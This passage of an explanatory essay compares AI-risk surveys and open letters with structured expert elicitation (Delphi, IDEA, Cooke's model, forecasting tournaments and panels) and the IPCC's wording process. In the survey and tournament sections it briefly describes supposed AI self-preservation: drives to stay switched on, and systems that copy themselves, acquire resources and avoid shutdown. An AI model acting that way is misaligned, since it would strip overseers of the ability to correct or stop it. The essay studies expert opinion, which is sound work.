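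*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, then cites the 38%. That figure is weak support for a consensus, since the other 62% gave less than 10%, but it is strong evidence against the idea that only a few eccentrics are worried.

### Agreeing on the priority without agreeing on the risk

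Grace and colleagues report broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority. Many of the respondents who agree must also have given low estimates of the risk. If "broad" means 70%, and 62% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, then at least 32% of respondents must be in both groups, because the two add up to 132%.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This group makes up about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33). They could sign the extinction statement on the precautionary reading and remain optimists.

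A smaller survey lets us compare the two kinds of belief more directly. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on a fellowship in Cambridge. He got 111 responses. The survey asked how far people agreed with nine statements, including these four. The averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

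| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

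The first two percentages add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 20% of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks. The average academic and the average industry researcher leaned the same way.

These views can be compatible. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, and keeps reading about people who put it at 50%, may well think that others exaggerate a danger that still deserves work. Field did not ask for probabilities, so we can't tell how many respondents thought this way. But his results help explain how a short statement about priorities could get the support of three quarters of a field where nearly half think the danger is overblown.

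The third statement is harder to interpret, because at least 19% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that could happen without AGI, such as a cyberattack on the power grid. Some may also have just agreed with whatever sounded reasonable at the time.

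### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that others overstate the risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation, and to think researchers should worry. Many respondents presumably held a mixture of both views.

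The first group also knew less about AI safety research. One of the terms Field asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. According to his results, 21% of respondents knew the term at least fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. In his abstract, Field instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

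The difference was largest for "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this term well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

He may be partly right, but the evidence is weak. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern could come before the knowledge. The sample also included safety researchers, at most about ten, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their work. They alone could account for some of the correlation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, so one explains about 5% of the variation in the other.

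Field also had respondents read a short, randomly assigned text, such as a summary of the arguments by Stuart Russell or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, we might expect Russell's summary to have had more effect. However, only 87 people completed this stage, so each text had about 22 readers, and a few minutes of reading can't teach people much.

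### How the wording changes the answers

In the table of questions from 2023, the median estimate for extinction because humans can't control AI was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general. But the narrower outcome can't be more likely, because it is one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the answers as a whole were inconsistent. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

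The forecasts of when AI will overtake people are even less consistent. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same about every *occupation*, and that forecast was 2116. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The forecasts also varied with the form of the question. Asking for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while asking for the chance by a given year gave one 34 years away.

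AI Impacts describes a more extreme case from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Some participants saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to give the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower. A drop that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

If this happened to AI researchers too, the 5% would be almost meaningless. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million but prefers whole numbers would write 0% or 1%. It adds that many respondents gave answers much higher than 5%, which can't all be clumsy attempts to express tiny probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that the respondents had a good reason for choosing 5% over, say, 2%.

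Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also mentions Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

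The UCL question has the opposite bias. It lets people name only one worry, so it doesn't record any concern that comes second. Neither survey is wrong, and neither result refutes the other, because the share of people most worried about existential risk (3%) and the median probability (5%) are very different measures.

### The people who did not reply

About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered it, as did about 10% of those invited to Field's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

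If 38% of the 15% who replied gave at least a 10% chance of a terrible outcome, they make up about 6% of the people invited. At the extremes, the 85% who didn't reply could all agree with them or all disagree, so the true share could be anywhere between 6% and 91%.

The truth is very unlikely to be near either end, and AI Impacts has some good evidence for this. Worried people might have been keener to take part, but respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Hardly anyone dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Sceptics like Dietterich may still have stayed away in larger numbers, though AI Impacts found few signs of it.

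The organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk took no such precautions when they asked attendees a slightly modified version of the first 2023 question before it began. The median answer was around 50%, ten times as high as among the researchers. The attendees were not all AI researchers and answered more than two years later, so self-selection is only part of the explanation. But the signatories of an open letter are also self-selected, and no one uses reminders and $50 payments to find out what the people who didn't sign believe.

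### Experts on AI, but not on the future

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and might lack forecasting skill. The risk of extinction also depends on how governments react to AI and whether companies cooperate, and researchers can't predict either just from knowing how to train a model. Forecasting panels try to address this by including people with a record of accurate predictions.

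The answers also go out of date quickly. The forecast date for AI that beats people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028, but by July 2026 Alex Cloud of Anthropic had already stopped writing his own code.

The UCL team collected its answers before AI companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The respondents may still worry most about misuse, but we can't assume that only 3% would name existential risk now. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and even those answers are more than two years old.

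### What the surveys can say about signatories

None of the surveys from 2023 to 2025 identifies which participants had signed a letter. Field told participants that he was not collecting personal information, and neither Grace and colleagues nor O'Donovan and colleagues report separate results for signatories. So the surveys can't show whether people who signed the extinction statement were more worried than colleagues who didn't.

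Surveys can still estimate one of the numbers that a count of signatures leaves unknown, the share of the field that is worried. If being worried means giving at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction, that share was probably around 38% to 51% in late 2023, provided that the respondents were typical. The signing rates remain unknown, but a survey could estimate them by adding one question about which letters respondents had signed.

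For a few famous signatories, we have public estimates of p(doom) instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, all well above the survey median of 5%. It lists less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who did not sign. These numbers are consistent with signatories being more worried than other researchers, but people who publish a p(doom) are unusual, so we can't infer from their estimates what the hundreds of other signatories believe.

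## What does structured expert elicitation measure that a signature does not?

Suppose five experts put the probability that AI causes human extinction this century at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. All five could sign the extinction statement, and the published list would show only their names. Structured expert elicitation formally collects their probabilities and the reasons behind them. Unlike in most surveys, the experts usually see each other's answers, argue about them and answer again.

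### Delphi: several rounds of private answers

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for military forecasting. The organisers send every expert the same questions, and each expert answers privately. The organisers then circulate a summary of the answers, and everybody answers again. After two or more rounds, the organisers combine the final answers mathematically, according to *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can disagree with a Turing Award winner without awkwardness.

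In the example, the expert who said 50% would learn that the other four had said 10% or less. She might lower her estimate to 30% because someone had found a flaw in her argument, or because she was tired of being the odd one out, and the final numbers would be the same either way.

She might also drop out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists expert dropout among the traditional limitations of Delphi. If she left after the first round, the group's mean would fall from 13% to 4%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

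The same review mentions 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI between 2014 and 2024, on subjects from health care to manufacturing. A Delphi study doesn't have to produce a probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used the method to find out which questions and methods experts thought AI forecasters should prioritise.

### IDEA: discussion without consensus

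IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a newer method related to Delphi. Each expert researches the question and privately gives an answer, usually a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees and discusses the anonymous answers. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

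The discussion lets people share evidence and agree on what the question means without having to agree on the answer. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to pick out emerging issues in the field, the organisers did not seek consensus and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), another common protocol, the group instead discusses its differences until it reaches a consensus.

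A discussion like this might have prevented Bruce Schneier's mistake with the extinction statement. Somebody would probably have asked whether "extinction" meant everyone dying or a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, and he would have noticed that he believed only in the second.

According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, IDEA has helped people predict accurately which research findings will replicate. People who helped develop IDEA wrote that paper, but replication is a good test because the results arrive fairly soon. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) attributed the slow uptake of structured protocols to a lack of worked examples and supplied one from natural resource management. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) wrote *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* as an introduction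 for people who run rare-disease trials.

IDEA can fail during the discussion. If a confident participant gets a fact wrong and the others believe it, all the second answers will be off in the same direction, and averaging them won't correct the error.

### Cooke's model: weighting experts by a test

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts instead. In his classical model, experts answer the questions the organisers care about along with "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't.

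For each quantity, an expert gives three values. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These values create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The organisers compare these expected shares (p) with the observed shares (s) over N seed questions by calculating

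D = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Here are two imaginary experts who each answered ten seed questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
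| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

Expert B was badly overconfident, since only four of the ten true answers fell inside ranges that should have contained nine. The model also scores experts on informativeness, giving higher scores for narrower ranges, because someone who always says "between zero and a billion" is well calibrated but useless. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the informativeness score. Even if B's answers were three times as informative as A's, B would get less than 1% of the total weight.

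Good seed questions are hard to find. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that using more of them makes the scores more reliable but takes more of the experts' time. The questions also have to be reasonably independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that the usual score penalizes calibrated experts too heavily when their errors on the seed questions are correlated. If all ten questions were about AI benchmarks and AI improved faster than expected, a good forecaster could miss most of them for that one reason.

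Some of the early evidence for Cooke's weights was also a bit circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and a colleague compared his weights with simple averages on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and scored both with his own formula. Later studies have partly addressed this by holding back some of the questions for testing.

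There are no past human extinctions to ask experts about, so the seed questions would have to cover something else, such as benchmark scores. Someone who is good at predicting benchmark scores may be no better than anyone else at predicting human extinction.

### Five experts and three group answers

Once the organisers have collected the experts' estimates, they have to combine them. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes combining them by discussion from combining them with a formula, and the choice of formula matters a lot for small probabilities.

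For the five experts at the start, the median is 5%. The mean is (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) / 5, or about 13%. A third method uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives 0.0358, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0358 / 1.0358, or about 3.5%.

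The table shows what happens to each result if one expert becomes more extreme.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |

If the most sceptical expert lowers their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean barely changes, the geometric mean falls by three quarters, and the median stays the same.

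The right way to combine the five estimates depends on why they differ. If one of the five experts understands the problem, and we have no idea which, the mean is right. If all five are making noisy guesses from much the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. Real panels face the same choice. Samotsvety (2024), a group of successful forecasters, combined estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for accidental biological or chemical disasters, as a precursor of existential risk, into 2.6%, whereas the ordinary mean would have been 4.3%.

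A headline that gives only the group's number also leaves out information, though less than a list of signatures does. The organisers can publish the five answers for readers to combine as they like, but nobody can work out those answers from five signatures.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has made the largest attempts to apply such methods to AI. From June to October 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Roughly half were experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and similar subjects. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting short-range questions, mostly about world affairs.

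The participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in a team of their own kind, then in a mixed team, and finally looked at another team's arguments. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reported that most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise, and treated the results as the gold standard for estimating biological risks.

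A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median answers for the period up to 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In the two AI rows, the experts are AI specialists. They thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so their AI estimates reflected more than their views on AI.

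Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of argument. They suggested that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they know that no result will embarrass them soon.

In the comments under the announcement, some participants gave more ordinary explanations for why the disagreement persisted. They had argued in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. By then he had forgotten his own reasoning. A video call might have worked better. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that this disagreement persists despite a lot of effort, but not that it would persist after every kind of discussion.

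The experts may also have been unusual. According to other comments that quote the report, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, which has worried about existential risk for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median might have been lower if the institute had recruited more widely.

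### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
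| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters did worse on every question. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But this is another case of dependent seed questions. Rapid progress in language models probably explains all four results, so they are closer to one result than to four, and the fair ratio may be nearer to 2.5 to 1.

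Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions were more or less worried about the long run, and found no significant correlation. So we can't use the short-range scores to decide between 3% and 0.38%. There were few questions, so the institute could have missed a weak relationship, and the next large batch of answers isn't due until 2030.

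### Two camps look for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. One camp consisted of worried AI experts, and the other mostly of sceptical superforecasters. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), followed.

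The worried camp gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity never recovers. The two camps discussed the arguments at length and again hardly changed their estimates.

They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. For each question that would have an answer by 2030, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and how worried they would be after a "yes" or a "no". One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

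The camps disagreed little about the next few years, and much of their dispute was about what happens afterwards. The worried camp thought that very capable AI could acquire goals of its own and that people might fail to control it. The sceptics expected slower change and thought people would respond in time, and they wanted strong evidence before accepting that anything would kill everyone. A forecasting question about 2030 can do little to resolve this disagreement about the burden of proof.

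When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried camp 40%. So the sceptics were also somewhat concerned about AI, and most of the gap was about existential catastrophe this century. Readers of the extinction statement can't tell from the signatures whether signatories are worried about this century or a later one, because the statement has no date.

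### A panel that answers repeatedly

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a fixed group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts roughly once a month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry, who had written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

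In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants gave the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. They also gave this probability for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. "Slow" meant AI that was still only a capable assistant, and "rapid" meant AI that could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the experts' medians, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and, for the middle row, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

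| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Nothing assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and one by 2030 is about twelve times as likely. Two experts with very different estimates may therefore agree about how dangerous powerful AI is and disagree only about when it will arrive. In their written reasons, participants also disagreed about whether society would respond in time. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident.

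The panel thought a smaller disaster was quite likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Someone could agree with these figures and still put the chance of extinction far below 1%.

Conditional forecasts are also useful for narrower policy questions. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts on biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of an epidemic caused by people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had reached certain capabilities. A government could use such forecasts to decide which capabilities to test for.

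The Forecasting Research Institute can measure how individuals change their minds by asking them the same question again. In the first wave, in summer 2025, it asked where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at 7 and electricity at 8. It asked again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose by 0.20 points among experts who answered both times, to 8.06, and by 0.39 among superforecasters, to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Bill Gates's second essay showed that he had become more worried, but most signatories never write a second essay.

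The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Demis Hassabis had wanted the extinction statement to include a sentence on benefits. Researchers can ask a panel about both risks and benefits, and these results suggest that many experts think rapid progress would make AI more dangerous and more useful.

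### When the question goes wrong

Elicitation still depends on people understanding the questions, and a long, careful question can be harder to understand than a short one. The panel's first report said the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would look most like the "rapid" scenario. But the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal described why the difference matters.

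Suppose that somebody gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects about 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 23% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is then

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 23% ≈ 37%

Reporting that figure as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by 14 percentage points. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably had too. The institute corrected the report but defended asking about the panel's future opinion, because "rapid" is too vague for anyone to score objectively. It also thought the error made little difference to the report's main findings, which seems fair for one question out of 18.

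People noticed the mistake because the institute had published the exact question. When people misread an open letter, we usually find out only if someone complains, as Schneier did.

### Letters and elicitation compared

| | Open letter | Structured elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Usually none | A number, sometimes with a range |
| Time horizon | Often missing or vague | A date, such as 2030 or 2100 |
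| Reasons | One shared text, occasionally with comments | Each participant's own explanation |
| Dissent | Absent, because dissenters don't sign | Visible in the spread of answers |
| Updating | Only if signatories speak up or sign something new | Measurable, if the same people answer again |
| Accountability | Public names, but claims that are hard to score | Scorable forecasts, but usually anonymous answers |
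| Public reach | Sometimes front-page news | Mostly specialists |

Signatories and anonymous panellists are accountable in different ways. Geoffrey Hinton signed the extinction statement publicly, so his colleagues can ask him to defend it, but no event short of extinction would show whether AI risk "should be a global priority". An anonymous panellist's benchmark forecast can be proved wrong within a year, though perhaps only the organisers will know who made it.

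A few people accept both kinds of accountability. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, published his own forecasts and their results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he admits that he had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

Scoring a forecast also requires exact rules for what counts, which letters rarely have. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

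### Small panels and no practice at extinction

Elicitation also has selection effects, because the panels are small and the organisers choose whom to invite. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, but in 2026, after four years of unexpectedly fast progress, the panel's experts put it at 5%. Experts in general may have become less worried, but it seems more likely that the institute asked different kinds of people, so neither number should be treated as the opinion of the whole field.

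Panelists also vary in how much effort they put into their forecasts. Todd described his forecasts for the panel as "formal (if rushed)", and someone who rushes through a questionnaire every month may not be thinking much harder than someone who signs a letter.

Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions may not be as accurate about extinction. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some highly consequential areas, and the longest looked years ahead rather than a century. Whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on politics and culture, and Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that even people who predicted AI's capabilities well have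 done worse on those subjects.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' judgements, because scores based on outcomes would arrive too late. The tournament tried this, and the participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because if most participants are sceptical, a sceptic can predict their judgements well by assuming that everybody thinks as he does.

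The institute now also asks AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median forecast of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with the human experts' 2%. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Such forecasts are cheap and easy to repeat, and the best AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the next step is to learn how quickly that skill declines on less ordinary ones. Even if models prove better than people at forecasting catastrophe, their forecasts would be evidence about the risk, not about what human experts believe.

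Elicitation has also reached far fewer people than the letters have. The tournament report is a 754-page PDF, while the extinction statement was short enough for Ursula von der Leyen to read aloud in a speech. The report is far more useful to an official who needs to know how much experts disagree, but it is little help to a researcher who won't speak up until she sees her colleagues' names on a letter.

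## How is climate consensus wording negotiated, and does AI have anything like it?

In 1988, two UN organisations founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes reports that run to thousands of pages. Each report comes with a summary for policymakers, which has to be short enough to read and still show how certain the experts are. Scientists draft the summary and governments approve it line by line. Nobody collects signatures for it. It carries weight because scientists and governments have argued over every sentence and agreed on the wording.

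### How a sentence gets into the summary

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess other scientists' published work, and *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that this involved 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments again on the final draft of the summary. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and these answers are published later, according to the IPCC's 2024 fact sheet on its review process.

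Governments then endorse the two texts differently, according to the IPCC's 2024 fact sheet on approval. They only "accept" the long report, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but don't discuss its wording. They "approve" the summary after discussing each line in detail with the authors in the room.

In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes these sessions partly from direct observation between 2014 and 2022. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors, who sit on a podium. If nobody objects to a sentence, the meeting moves on. If somebody does, the authors respond and may offer new wording. If that fails and only a few delegations are unhappy, they go into a "huddle" at the back of the room. If more are unhappy, they form a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which can go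 on for days. The sentence then returns to the full meeting. If a few countries still object, the IPCC can record their disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, but if many do, it usually deletes the sentence.

IPCC authors have some power too, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent. In 2014, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

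### What "likely" means

Signatories of the extinction statement could each decide for themselves how large "the risk" was. By contrast, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives IPCC authors a shared vocabulary for describing uncertainty.

Confidence describes how solid the basis for a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high" confidence. They have no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should lead to more confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a confidence level.

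Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence and likelihood can differ. For example, we can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Authors who don't know whether something will happen are not allowed to call it "about as likely as not", because that would mean claiming to know that the probability is near a half.

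The probabilities can come from statistics, models or expert judgement, and Mastrandrea and colleagues recommended formal elicitation where it suits the question. They also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy they suggested was for each author to write down an estimate before the discussion, as participants do in IDEA. Authors must leave a "traceable account" of how they reached each key finding, so a critic can look up why they chose "likely" rather than "very likely". If the evidence is overwhelming, they can drop the qualifiers and state the finding as fact.

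### One sentence from 1990 to 2021

In 1990 the IPCC thought that unequivocal detection of human influence on the climate was not likely for a decade or more. Its later summaries contain these findings:

| Year | Finding | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate | None given |
| 2001 | Most of the warming of the last 50 years is likely due to greenhouse gases | At least 66% |
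| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century is very likely due to greenhouse gases from human activity | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | At least 95% |
| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Presented as fact |

At the bottom of each range, the odds rose from about 2 to 1 in 2001 to 9 to 1 in 2007 and 19 to 1 in 2013. Open letters on AI can't be compared this way because they differ in their wording, their signatories and what they ask for.

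The claim also changed. From 2001 to 2013, it was that humans had caused most of the warming or were its dominant cause, but the 2021 sentence doesn't say how much they caused. It would still be true if humans had caused only a third of the warming, which would make the 2013 finding false. The weaker claim is easier to be certain about, but the IPCC still supported the stronger one. Another paragraph of the 2021 summary gives a best estimate of about 1.07 °C for human-caused warming, practically all of the observed rise.

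The IPCC had already used the word "unequivocal" in 2007, but Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) points out that the word then described the warming, not its cause. Someone who remembered only the word could easily think the IPCC had settled the question of human responsibility 14 years before it did.

### Three days in Madrid

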